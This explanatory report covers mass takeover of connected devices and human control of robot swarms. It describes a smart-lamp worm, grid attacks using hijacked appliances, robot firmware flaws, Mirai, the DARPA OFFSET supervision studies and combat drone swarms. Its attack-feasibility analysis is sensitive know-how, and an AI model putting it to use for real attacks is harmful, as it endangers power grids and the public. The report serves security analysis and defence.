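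The model also ignores blockages at junctions, on the grounds that randomly placed cars would rarely cause one. This simplification matters more for robotaxis, because those that wait at dark signals gather at junctions, where a single car can hold up traffic on two streets. San Francisco's blackout area had 829 Waymo cars, most of which kept moving or soon moved again. That is far fewer than the 2,500 stalled cars that left most of the modelled Manhattan street network intact, yet the Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance. The model's threshold therefore does not show how large a robotaxi fleet can safely be.

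Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate communication networks. The four largest car makers in New York State each account for about a tenth of its registered vehicles. In the model, disabling one maker's cars at rush hour has a more than 40 per cent chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network, and disabling two makers' cars raises this above 95 per cent. If 20 separate communication networks each served 5 per cent of the cars, hacking one would have a less than 10 per cent chance of breaking up the street network. This protects against a fault or attack that stays within one communication network, but a blackout would knock out traffic lights for cars on all of them.

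## Taking over many connected devices at once

The Manhattan traffic model assumes that hackers have already disabled the cars and doesn't explain how they could get control of so many. Researchers have studied that question most closely with household devices. Lamps, thermostats, water heaters and cameras now often contain small computers and radios, and engineers call such devices the Internet of Things, or IoT. Lamps of the same model have the same software flaws, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over thousands. The attacker would then control a sensor-actuator network made up of devices from thousands of separate households.

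### A worm that jumps from lamp to lamp

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one device to the next without anyone's help. Most worms travel over the internet, but *IoT Goes Nuclear* (Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2016) describes one that could spread across a city by radio, from each infected smart lamp to the lamps around it.

Philips Hue lamps, which went on sale in 2012, use a low-power radio standard called ZigBee to communicate with a bridge, a small box that links them to the owner's phone. Two protections are meant to keep strangers out. A lamp should accept a command to leave its network only if the transmitter is within a few centimetres, and it should accept new firmware, the software built into the device, only if Philips has encrypted and authenticated it with a secret key.

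Ronen and colleagues got past both. A programming error in the lamps' radio software let them take control from much further away. They also worked out the secret key with equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. Every lamp of a given model had the same key, so they needed the key from only one lamp to produce firmware that all the others would accept.

A worm would combine the two. An infected lamp would take over a neighbouring lamp and replace its firmware, and the neighbour would then do the same to others. The attacker would only need to plug in the first lamp. The worm would not use the internet, so internet providers could not block it, and splitting up a building's computer network would not contain it either.

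### How many lamps it takes to cross Paris

The worm would die out after a few lamps if the city had too few of them, but above the percolation threshold it could reach most of the lamps in the city. Ronen and colleagues estimated the number of lamps at the threshold as

N = 1.128 · A / (π · (D/2)²),

where A is the area of the city, D is the greatest distance at which one lamp can infect another, and 1.128 is a constant from percolation theory. At this density, a lamp has on average about four and a half others within range. One or two would not be enough, because many of a lamp's neighbours are also neighbours of each other and so do not carry the infection any further.

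Paris covers about 105 square kilometres. With D at 100 metres, the formula gives roughly 15,000 lamps. The estimate assumes randomly located lamps in a flat, roughly circular city with few tall buildings to block the signal. Its weakest assumption is the range. ZigBee's official figures run from 70 metres indoors to 400 outdoors, but Philips engineers told the team that the range can be less than 30 metres in a dense city. The formula squares the distance, so the estimate depends heavily on the range chosen.

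| Range from lamp to lamp | Where the figure comes from | Lamps needed in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | ZigBee's outdoor range | about 940 |
| 100 metres | The team's assumption | about 15,000 |
| 70 metres | ZigBee's indoor range | about 31,000 |
| 30 metres | Philips engineers, for a dense city | about 168,000 |

The paper says that Paris had "almost certainly" passed the threshold, which is believable if the threshold is 15,000 lamps but much less so if it is 168,000. It gives no count for Paris and relies on the lamps' popularity in Europe. It also argues that if smart lighting made up 5 per cent of Philips Lighting's consumer sales, the company must have shipped millions of units in 2015. But 5 per cent of those sales is only about €26 million, which works out to €13 per unit for two million units.

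Real lamps are also clustered rather than scattered at random, because people tend to buy several for one home. A second lamp in the same living room hardly extends the worm's reach, so the true threshold is probably higher than the formula suggests. A worm could still spread through a neighbourhood where many homes had smart lamps.

### What the team tested and what Philips fixed

To test the takeover, the team installed three lamps in a university building and took control of them from a car about 50 metres away, first parked and then moving. The command to leave the network worked from more than 150 metres away. In a second test, the team put five lamps on the third floor of an office building in Beer Sheva, Israel, and hung their equipment under a drone. The lamps began to respond when the drone took off about 350 metres away. As it came closer, the team gained full control and made the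 lamps flash SOS in Morse code.

The researchers tested the firmware separately, on lamps they owned, and changed only the version name that the lamp reported. In the abstract, they say they "developed and verified" the infection, but they never combined the two parts, for fear of creating a working worm, so no lamp infected another. The experiments are strong evidence that each part works, but how fast and how far a real outbreak would spread remains uncertain.

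Ronen and colleagues reported the takeover flaw in July 2016, and Philips released an update that October. The update cut the range at which one lamp could infect another to a metre or less. By the same formula, Paris would then need about 150 million lamps, or about 70 per resident, for an infection to spread across the city.

The update can prevent a citywide outbreak without reaching every lamp. An updated lamp can't pass the worm on, so only lamps without the update count towards the threshold. If Paris had 60,000 lamps and the threshold was 15,000, updating slightly more than three-quarters of them would be enough. Someone with a transmitter in the street could still attack the remaining lamps.

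The October update fixed the range problem, but a shared key is still a risk because anyone who extracts it from one lamp has it for all of them. The team recommended giving each lamp its own key, or using digital signatures that a lamp can check but not produce.

### Air conditioners against the power grid

Some connected appliances use much more electricity than lamps. An air conditioner draws about 1 kilowatt and an electric water heater about 5. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated what could happen if an attacker who already controlled many such appliances switched them on or off together.

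A power grid can store very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. A sudden rise in demand slows the spinning generators, and the frequency of the supply drops below its normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which leaves even less power. A sudden fall in demand speeds the generators up, which can also make them disconnect.

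Even a rise in demand too small to upset the frequency can overload power lines. Physical laws determine how electricity divides among the lines, so operators have little control over its route. When an overloaded line switches off, the electricity it carried moves to other lines, which may then overload too. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

Soltan and colleagues studied frequency using a standard test model, a much simplified version of the grid in western North America. It has nine buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and a total demand of 315 megawatts. When demand rose by about 30 per cent, all the generators disconnected and the grid shut down within ten seconds. Switching on 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters would add that much demand. These numbers apply only to the model, and an attack on a grid with a hundred times the demand would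 take about a hundred times as many devices.

"BlackIoT" simulated cascading failures using data from the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. With the 2008 data, a 1 per cent rise in demand, equivalent to switching on 210,000 air conditioners, made 263 lines fail and cut off 86 per cent of demand. With the 2004 data, a 1 per cent rise made one line fail and nobody lost power, possibly because fewer lines were already heavily loaded than in 2008.

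An attacker could do similar damage without raising total demand. When the simulated attacker increased demand in some places and reduced it in others, changes of only about 80 megawatts cut off 85 per cent of demand on the 2008 grid.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that these might be worst cases, because they had not fully modelled the measures that contain a first failure. They also noted that an air conditioner takes 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which may be too slow to cause a sudden drop in frequency. The appliances would all have to be on the same grid, whereas an attacker flooding a website with traffic can use devices anywhere in the world.

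### The reply from power engineers

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added the missing protections. The most important is load shedding, which automatically cuts off selected groups of customers, but not hospitals, when the frequency falls too low. In their simulations it disconnects a total of 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz, 15 per cent at 58.9 and 25 per cent at 58.3.

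They first tried it on the nine-bus model with a 15 per cent rise in demand. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected. With load shedding, 15 per cent of demand lost power and the grid stabilised.

The researchers then simulated a real regional grid in North America, which they had agreed not to name. The grid has more than 5,000 buses and a demand of about 82 gigawatts. Raising that demand by 1 per cent would take more than 800,000 air conditioners, and raising it by 30 per cent would take about 24 million.

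| Sudden rise in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Poland 2008: 263 lines fail, 86 per cent of demand cut off. Poland 2004: one line fails, nobody cut off | No protection needed |
| 10 per cent | Poland 2004: 11 lines fail, 46 per cent of demand cut off | Load shedding cuts off 5 per cent of demand, and no cascade follows |
| 30 per cent | Nine-bus model: all generators disconnect | Load shedding cuts off up to 25 per cent of demand, and parts of the grid run at different frequencies |

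Huang and colleagues conclude that a blackout of the whole system would be very hard to cause. Most people would also call it a blackout if customers making up a quarter of that grid's demand, about 20 gigawatts, lost power. The distinction matters for recovery, because operators can reconnect customers to a running grid, while restarting one that has shut down completely takes days.

### Which assumptions make the difference

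Much of the disagreement is about how well prepared the grid was before the attack. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working after it loses any single component, such as a large generator. To meet the rule, Texas keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, nearly four times what a 1 per cent rise in demand at its peak would require. Huang and colleagues were therefore surprised that such a small rise could bring down the Polish grid, and suspected that the 2008 model did not meet the rule.

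Soltan and colleagues argued that extra demand sends power along different lines than the loss of a generator does, so a grid may survive one and not the other. That is true, but if the rise in demand is spread evenly over the whole grid, as Huang and colleagues assume, the flow on most lines should grow by about 1 per cent, which would overload only lines that were already almost full.

The papers also treat overloaded lines differently. In the Polish simulations, a line fails as soon as it exceeds its capacity. In the 2019 simulations, a line stays in service until the current passes twice its limit. Beyond that, it disconnects faster as the overload grows, taking just under a second at three times the limit. Immediate failure is too pessimistic an assumption, because real lines can exceed their capacity for a while. But the 2019 rule is optimistic, because an overloaded line heats up and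 sags, and may touch trees below it.

One of the 2019 tests also came closer to disconnecting generators than its conclusion suggests. Hijacked appliances raised demand and then cut it sharply, and the frequency settled at 61.7 hertz. No generators disconnected, because they do so immediately only at 61.8 hertz. But under the settings listed in the same paper, they also disconnect after 30 seconds at 61.6 hertz or higher, so operators would have had very little time to bring the frequency down.

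Huang and colleagues assume that every protective device works, although they note that wrongly set devices have contributed to real blackouts. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) more directly challenge their assumption that the hijacked appliances are spread evenly over the grid. Cardenas also co-wrote the 2019 reply. *MaDIoT 2.0*, the 2022 paper, argues that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could strike when and where it was least stable. Such an attacker would need far more information than the one in the 2018 paper, who needed no inside knowledge of the grid.

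The same number of hijacked appliances can also be more dangerous when total demand for electricity is low. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) examines the pandemic, when lockdowns reduced demand. In South Africa, peak demand fell by about a fifth, so the appliances' share of the total would have been about 25 per cent larger. Fewer large generators may also be spinning at such times, which makes the grid's frequency change faster.

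Nobody can safely test such an attack on a working grid, so researchers have to rely on simulations. The 2019 results suggest that air conditioners are unlikely to cause a continental blackout if operators follow the rules and the grid's protections work, but they do not rule out large deliberate power cuts. *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks* proposes ways for operators to set generators in advance so that no line would overload immediately after an attack, or so that they could clear any overload quickly.

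### Robots that could infect other robots

Unlike a hijacked lamp or water heater, a hijacked robot can move around and touch things. In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the public record of the flaw, credits Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov with finding it. The flaw affected every four-legged Go2 and B2 and every humanoid G1 and H1 that had the firmware current at the time.

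The flaw, in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, gave an attacker complete control. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers warned that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. As with the lamps, part of the problem was secret keys written into the product's software, according to TechRadar's *Calm down everyone*.

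The researchers warned that the flaw would allow an infection to spread between robots, but they did not describe an actual outbreak. TechRadar notes that spread would depend on how owners had set up their robots and whether they had installed updates. It would also depend on density, and there are far fewer walking robots than smart lamps. But the lamp formula assumes that devices stay in place. A robot could pick up an infection at a trade fair and carry it back to a warehouse full of similar machines, so an infection could spread even where robots are usually too far apart. In a coordinated group, a hijacked robot could also act as a Byzantine robot with genuine credentials.

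The researchers first contacted Unitree about the flaw on 14 May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years. On 20 September the researchers made the flaw public, so both owners and potential attackers could learn about it while it was still in the current firmware.

### Why cleaning up takes so long

The best-known example of mass hijacking is Mirai, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices under common control. It consisted mainly of internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. At its height it had about 600,000 devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Bursztein, Cochran and colleagues, recounts how it overwhelmed several prominent targets in late 2016 by flooding them with internet traffic. In October, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find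 websites, took down Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others. The following month, Mirai knocked more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline.

The FBI traced the three men who wrote Mirai, and they pleaded guilty and agreed to help with investigations. Catching them could not stop Mirai, because its code had already leaked and somebody else had used it against Dyn. Five years after the first attacks, *The Circle Of Life* (Alrawi, Lever and colleagues, 2021) warned that defences might still be inadequate to clean up a similar outbreak. More recent botnets have exploited the same kinds of predictable weakness, according to *The three million device takedown reveals why your IoT security theater failed*, by the security company Sprocket Security.

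Hijacked devices belong to many different people, most of whom have no reason to suspect anything. A camera that is flooding a website with traffic may still show its owner the front door, and a hijacked thermostat's changes can look like normal automatic control. Grid operators see only the combined demand of many homes, so they can't tell which homes have hijacked devices. They can stop the hijacked appliances in an area by cutting power to all of it, but this also cuts off homes that have none.

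Cleaning an infected device does little good if the weakness that let the malware in remains. Suppose malware reinfects a vulnerable camera one day after each cleaning, on average, and the owner takes ten days to notice and clean it again. The camera is then infected for ten days out of every eleven. Even if the owner responds twice as fast, it is infected for five days out of six. The owner can stop the reinfections only by removing the weakness, for example by changing the password or updating the firmware.

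Updates can fail as well. Ronen and colleagues point out that a worm that replaces a lamp's firmware could make the lamp reject any further updates. The lamps are glued shut, so people would have to replace the infected ones. Unsold lamps would also be at risk, because a new lamp could be infected as soon as someone switched it on, before it downloaded the fix. If an attacker only disconnected the lamps without changing their firmware, owners could recover them by bringing each one within a few centimetres of its bridge.

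Many products also connect to a cloud service, a set of servers through which the manufacturer can send updates and owners can control their devices from a phone. This gives the manufacturer something close to a stop command for every device it has sold that is online and still runs its software. An attacker who broke into the service could have the same power without infecting the devices one by one. *MaDEVIoT* (2023), which extends the research on power grids to electric-vehicle chargers, notes that attackers could hijack either the charging stations or the servers that manage them. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security by Gong, Chen and colleagues, describes a subtler danger, in which a compromised cloud service changes the information that a robot's AI model receives and so affects what the robot does.

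Dividing the devices among separate servers, like the separate networks proposed for connected cars, would prevent the manufacturer from stopping them all with a single command in an emergency. Requiring two people to approve any command sent to every device would make misuse harder, but it would also delay an emergency stop.

With high-wattage appliances, even a manufacturer's stop command could be dangerous. If a company switched off all its hijacked water heaters at once, electricity demand would fall as abruptly as in an attack. In Soltan and colleagues' nine-bus grid model, a sudden fall in demand of about 20 per cent made the generators disconnect. The company could switch the heaters off in small groups over several minutes, but the attacker would still control the rest until the company finished.

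## One person commanding a hundred robots

Hijacked lamps and heaters are hard to stop partly because they belong to thousands of people. A group of robots with one owner and one operator should be easier to halt, if the operator can keep track of what they are doing. From 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested how many robots one person could manage in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme.

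According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the agency envisaged small infantry units using large teams of air and ground robots. Two groups of companies and universities built competing systems and tested them in six field experiments at mock towns where soldiers train for urban combat. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe their own team's system in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*. Its robots were small commercial models that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The team took up to 55 drones and 30 ground vehicles to the third experiment. It took up to 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles to the last, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and added up to 100 simulated robots.

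In a typical mission, the robots searched the town for clues to the location of an important target. Printed tags stood for clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot over Bluetooth, and it then had to give up its task until a "medic" revived it.

### Giving orders to groups

Nobody could steer that many robots individually. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe the other OFFSET system, led by Northrop Grumman, and explain a measure called fan-out. It estimates how many similar robots one operator can handle:

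fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator takes to give it new instructions. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is (600 + 30) / 30 = 21. To reach 100, the operator would have to instruct each robot in about six seconds. But if each order takes 30 seconds to give and goes to a group of five robots, the same operator can handle 105.

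This works only if the robots in a group can coordinate among themselves. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two robots push a box from its corners, and the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. The formula also holds only if the robots need attention at different times. If they all need it at once, a queue forms, as it did for Waymo's remote assistants.

The commander in the system that Adams and colleagues studied wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town, and gave orders called tactics, such as searching the outside of a building. A central program, the dispatcher, could choose suitable robots nearby, and each robot then planned its own route. The team also prepared mission plans in advance, which the commander launched in stages. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*,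 Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback choosing a play.

Because this system had a central dispatcher, it was closer to a fleet than to a swarm in the strict sense, although the robots shared their positions to stay out of one another's way. Taranta and colleagues likewise say that "multi-robot system" is a more accurate term for their system. They report that one person used it to control 174 robots at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

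### Half an hour of overload in 17 hours

Adams and colleagues measured how hard their two commanders were working during 12 shifts at the last experiment. Because of rain, four of these shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. Both commanders had helped to develop the system.

A chest strap recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

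The score reached the overload level in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. (The paper's figure of 3.2 per cent is apparently the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones.) The longest unbroken spell at that level lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

Overload was much more common when the pressure was high. On 16 November, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real robots at once while visitors watched. During the 35-minute visit, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. The commander had rated their own stress at the maximum shortly before the start.

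The scores are less precise than they look. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team could not measure visual workload, which was probably one of the heaviest demands. The team instead used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, which would hide any moments when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter kept failing, and the team replaced its missing readings with random values in a realistic range. Stress sometimes made the scores too high, because it raises the heart rate and the software then reported heavy physical work when the commander was hardly moving.

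### Six minutes before a recall

The longest overload came on 17 November, when the swarm was not at its largest. The commander was trying to give orders to about 30 simulated robots while the system kept failing. The robots communicated through a mobile network with a base station, and each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart the dispatcher and every robot.

That afternoon, with gusts of up to 45 kilometres an hour, the team tried again with 81 real robots and 30 simulated ones. The commander launched the mission plan at 1.31 pm, but the headset was not receiving the robots' positions. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began to fall. The team's main theory is that the wind tilted them beyond a limit in their settings, after which they stopped correcting their balance. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the drones, but the commander couldn't issue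 orders until the position data returned. The recall began at 1.37 pm.

A commander's display can also look normal but be out of date. On another occasion, the team kept giving the robots tasks while the displayed positions were at least half a minute old. One commander said afterwards that they had been "flying blind".

Taranta and colleagues also note that when robots rely on a base station, two robots side by side can't warn each other of a collision unless both are connected to it. Their own robots could communicate directly and relay messages, which removes one way for all the robots to lose contact with each other at once, but an operator's order still needs a route through the robots.

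### What two expert commanders can show

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" Their results, from two operators, show that it is possible for a highly trained person to direct a large mixed group of robots outdoors for hours, with only short periods of overload. Two operators are too few to show how often others would manage it, especially since these two had worked on the project for four years and used the interface for several hours every week.

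In the shifts where the team measured a single commander's workload, the number of robots passed 100 only when simulated ones were included. On the main days, the team had between 81 and 93 real robots. The interface treated both kinds alike, so simulated robots added to what the commander had to follow. But they never blocked one another's way or fell in the wind, and commanders spent much of their effort on problems like these.

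One person gave the robots their orders, but other people watched for danger, changed the drones' batteries every 10 to 20 minutes, ran the dispatcher and walked through the launch area to revive neutralised drones. A team leader often told the commander which building to search. The evidence falls well short of showing that one person could do all these jobs.

In the final shift, the team prepared 140 real robots and had two commanders, each responsible for half of the area. One felt that sharing the job reduced the workload, while the other felt that it added work because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing. Adams told Mobility Engineering Tech that she was not presenting the work as "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

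### Why a second order can come too early

When many robots took off together, some blocked others. The commanders usually waited, because the robots could often find a way out by themselves. On the day of the visit, the commander stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving, and the workload score rose sharply. The study does not establish whether stepping in cleared the jam faster.

With some swarms, an operator does better to wait before giving a new order. After an order, a swarm needs time to settle as the robots respond to one another, and a new order that arrives too early can leave it in a worse state than the same order given later. Walker and colleagues called this "neglect benevolence" in 2012.

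Suppose two tight clusters of robots are 60 metres apart, and each robot can hear others up to 20 metres away. The operator broadcasts an order to gather. The clusters drive towards each other, each at 1 metre a second, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres every second. The operator then wants to send them north. When ordered north, each robot drives that way in step with any others it can hear.

If the operator waits 25 seconds before sending the order, the gap shrinks to 10 metres. The clusters can communicate at that distance, and they go north as one group. If the operator sends the order after 10 seconds, the gap is still 40 metres. Both clusters then drive north side by side, out of contact, and the gap never closes.

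A delayed display makes the right moment harder to judge. If the picture is ten seconds old, the operator still sees a gap of 40 metres when the clusters have just come within range. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) gives an example in which repeatedly telling a partly broken-up swarm to join together may break it up further.

When an operator needs to intervene at once, the safest order is one that each robot can carry out alone, such as stopping where it is, because it doesn't depend on the swarm having settled. But stopping the clusters after 10 seconds would leave them out of contact, and drones that stop halfway through a manoeuvre may be in one another's way. An order to regroup elsewhere is riskier because it relies on coordination that may already be failing. Engineers should therefore test emergency orders during manoeuvres as well as on a swarm already in formation.

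Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or very quick decisions, which would include many military ones.

### Orders that work indirectly

A swarm has no single body to receive an order, so the operator has to influence the robots and rely on their interactions to produce the intended result. Verbruggen describes four ways to do this.

| Form of command | Example | Main difficulty |
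|---|---|---|
| Choose a ready-made behaviour | The operator picks "search" or "guard" from a playbook | The designers decided in advance what the options are |
| Change a setting | The operator raises α, the number of neighbours each robot tries to keep | The effect on the whole group is hard to predict, so engineers mostly adjust settings during development |
| Direct a leader | The operator drives one robot and the others respond to it | Continuous steering needs a fast connection and up-to-date information |
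| Change the surroundings | The operator places a real or virtual beacon that attracts the robots | The operator must understand how the swarm will react, which is hard for beginners |

The form of command only partly determines how much control a person has. *Robotic Swarms*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) brief based on its 2020 report, also covers how the order reaches the robots and how they coordinate to carry it out. An order to search a street could go to one central controller, down a chain of leaders or to the whole group at once. The robots might then follow a leader, vote, bid for tasks in an auction or react to one another. A person orders the search in every case, but how well that person can predict which robot will go where varies greatly.

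Verbruggen gives several reasons why operators may lose control even with a good form of command. Automating more of the work lets an operator handle more robots, but an operator with little to do may get bored and stop paying attention. If something then goes wrong, the operator needs time to understand the situation before acting. People also tend to judge a swarm by how it looks, which can be a poor guide to how well it is working.

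The interface affects whose decisions the machine carries out. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis commanders write their own rules before a mission for what the system may do, whereas Patriot operators choose from modes its designers programmed. A swarm playbook is more like Patriot. It is quick to use, but it may have no suitable play for a situation its designers did not foresee.

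Lost communications and unpredictability make these problems worse. Sending live updates from every robot takes a lot of bandwidth, and passing them through leaders causes delays. Verbruggen also cites researchers who think it may be difficult even to abort a mission when a swarm that relies on emergent behaviour acts dangerously or unexpectedly.

The Fort Campbell experiment took place two years after her paper came out, and it answers part of her concern about attention. It provides much less evidence about unpredictability. The OFFSET commanders could see which robots had which task because a central dispatcher had assigned the tasks, and her most serious concerns are about swarms without a central dispatcher.

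### How far higher-level orders help

Higher-level orders are the main reason to think that people can control large swarms. UNIDIR considers direct control of every unit counterproductive and probably impossible, and says human involvement has to focus on the swarm as a whole. Some OFFSET researchers designed orders that stay the same regardless of the number of robots. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the operator marks on a touchscreen how the robots should spread over an area, and the system sends this pattern to every ground robot. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) explains that each robot keeps choosing movements that bring the group's coverage closer to the pattern, so the operator doesn't have to manage them one by one. The researchers tried this in an OFFSET field experiment, but had not yet tested how much it reduced the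 operator's mental effort.

The two commanders' experience supports the idea. Both said that choosing individual robots added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the team mixed real and simulated drones, because the dispatcher would assign either kind. The commander therefore had to pick out only simulated drones from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones.

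This is a serious limit on higher-level orders, which save effort when it doesn't matter which robot does the job. In an emergency it often matters, and the operator may have to go back to selecting robots one at a time when time is shortest. Designers could prepare group orders for such cases, for example one that keeps every real drone near people on the ground.

Taking a few robots away from an overloaded operator may not bring immediate relief either. In 2026, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* reported two studies in which a total of 34 people monitored simulated drone swarms that changed size between rounds. Small changes hardly affected their performance. But people still felt as busy as before after a small reduction, and their workload stayed low after a small increase. Large changes in either direction weakened both effects. The participants only monitored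 simulated drones, so an operator who also gives orders, or who works with real robots, may react differently.

Operators could give higher-level orders more easily in ordinary language. In 2019, Verbruggen noted that engineers were working on interfaces that used language, gestures and touch, but that machines could not understand what words meant and might not grasp an operator's intentions for a long time. Language models have since become far better at turning a sentence into a list of tasks. Even when a machine understands the words, an order such as "Search the houses by the river, but keep away from people" leaves a lot to decide, including how far away to stay and what a drone should do if somebody walks towards it. If a hundred robots share one wrong interpretation, they will all make the same mistake, which is a common-mode failure.

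Williamson, Taranta and colleagues argue in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (2023) that an interface must convey commands accurately as well as be intuitive. Verbruggen mentions one safeguard, simulating an order before sending it so that the operator can see what the robots would do. That would suit a spoken search order, but it takes time, so an order to stop should go straight to the robots.

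## Drone swarms in combat

A stop order only works if it reaches the robots. In a war, the enemy tries to block radio signals by jamming them, which means drowning them out with noise. Armies therefore want drones that can work together with few instructions from the ground. Ukraine has used such drones against Russian forces since about 2024, and Russia appears to have used its own since 2025. The groups reported so far have usually had two to eight drones.

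Some experts doubt that the groups of drones now used in combat deserve the name "swarm". Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, argues in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that "single operator, multi-platform" better describes today's technology. He says Ukraine's battlefields have not seen swarms "on any meaningful scale". Yet in September 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* had reported the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a swarm. Tollast told the newspaper that the Ukrainian operations fell short of a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones reacting together, but that even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive.

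### Four degrees of coordination

Drone attacks differ in how closely the drones coordinate. In a massed launch, many drones attack at about the same time but exchange no information after take-off. Ukraine sent 1,336 drones against Russia on the night of 15 November 2026, its largest such attack of the war, according to Gândul's *Cel mai mare bombardament lansat de Ucraina asupra Rusiei* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Russian attack drones of two types in the week to 4 November, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91%*. These totals show how many drones each side can launch, but not whether any of them coordinated.

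A closer form of coordination keeps drones from choosing the same target. If ten drones each picked one of ten vehicles at random, they would pick only six or seven different vehicles on average. Britain's Brimstone missile has avoided this problem for more than 20 years. The first missile in a salvo attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (an Economist article from 2026).

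In a shared search, drones divide up an area and combine what they find. Group replanning requires the most coordination. When a drone is lost, runs low on battery or finds something new, the group divides the remaining work again. The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) cites a 2018 US military simulation in which 800 drones acting as a swarm destroyed more targets in two hours than 1,000 acting independently.

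Most drone "swarms" in the news are massed launches. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word for large Russian attacks with Shaheds, which are long-range attack drones. One reason for this usage is that people on the ground can count drones but can't see whether they are exchanging data. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow front. The Economist article suggested that swarms might have played a role, but the number of drones alone is not evidence of that. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian bombers in 2025, 117 drones flew with partly automatic controls. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like", but partly automatic control does not show that the drones coordinated with each other.

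Massed launches are also much easier to arrange, because planners can work out the routes in advance. Drones that replan as a group have to keep exchanging data during the flight. If every drone must exchange data with every other, a group of eight needs 28 links and a group of 100 needs 4,950. A Ukrainian officer told The Wall Street Journal that his drones had at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

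Each drone could instead exchange data only with its nearest neighbours, like the robots under the turn-back rule. That would limit the traffic, but news of a lost drone would take longer to reach the whole group. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because of these networks. The technology also makes each drone more expensive, a serious drawback for an army that loses so many. Ukraine produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024.

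### Which decisions stay with a person

The systems that armies have reportedly used in the field leave very different decisions to people.

| System | What a person decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-drone control (Ukraine) | The destination, and how each drone flies in the final minutes | Routes for the group that avoid collisions |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | The area and each target | How to reach the area and wait there |
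| Swarmer (Ukraine) | The area to search and the order to attack | The route, which drone strikes and when |
| Israel's drones in Gaza, 2021 | Probably each strike, which other weapons carried out | Unclear |
| V2U (Russia) | Probably the area, before launch | Reportedly the target |

The best-documented Ukrainian system is software from the company Swarmer. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone flies with two others that carry small bombs. The reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian trench, and the software then selects which of the other two drops its bombs, and when. An officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times told The Wall Street Journal that a mission takes three people, compared with nine without it. He said his unit usually flew three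 drones, and others had flown as many as eight together.

Swarmer says that a human makes the final decision to fire. According to the newspaper, the operator gives the drones an area to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. This could mean that the operator looks at the position before giving the command, or that the operator gives the command in advance. In the second case, the software would decide what counts as an enemy position, and the human would choose only the area and the kind of target.

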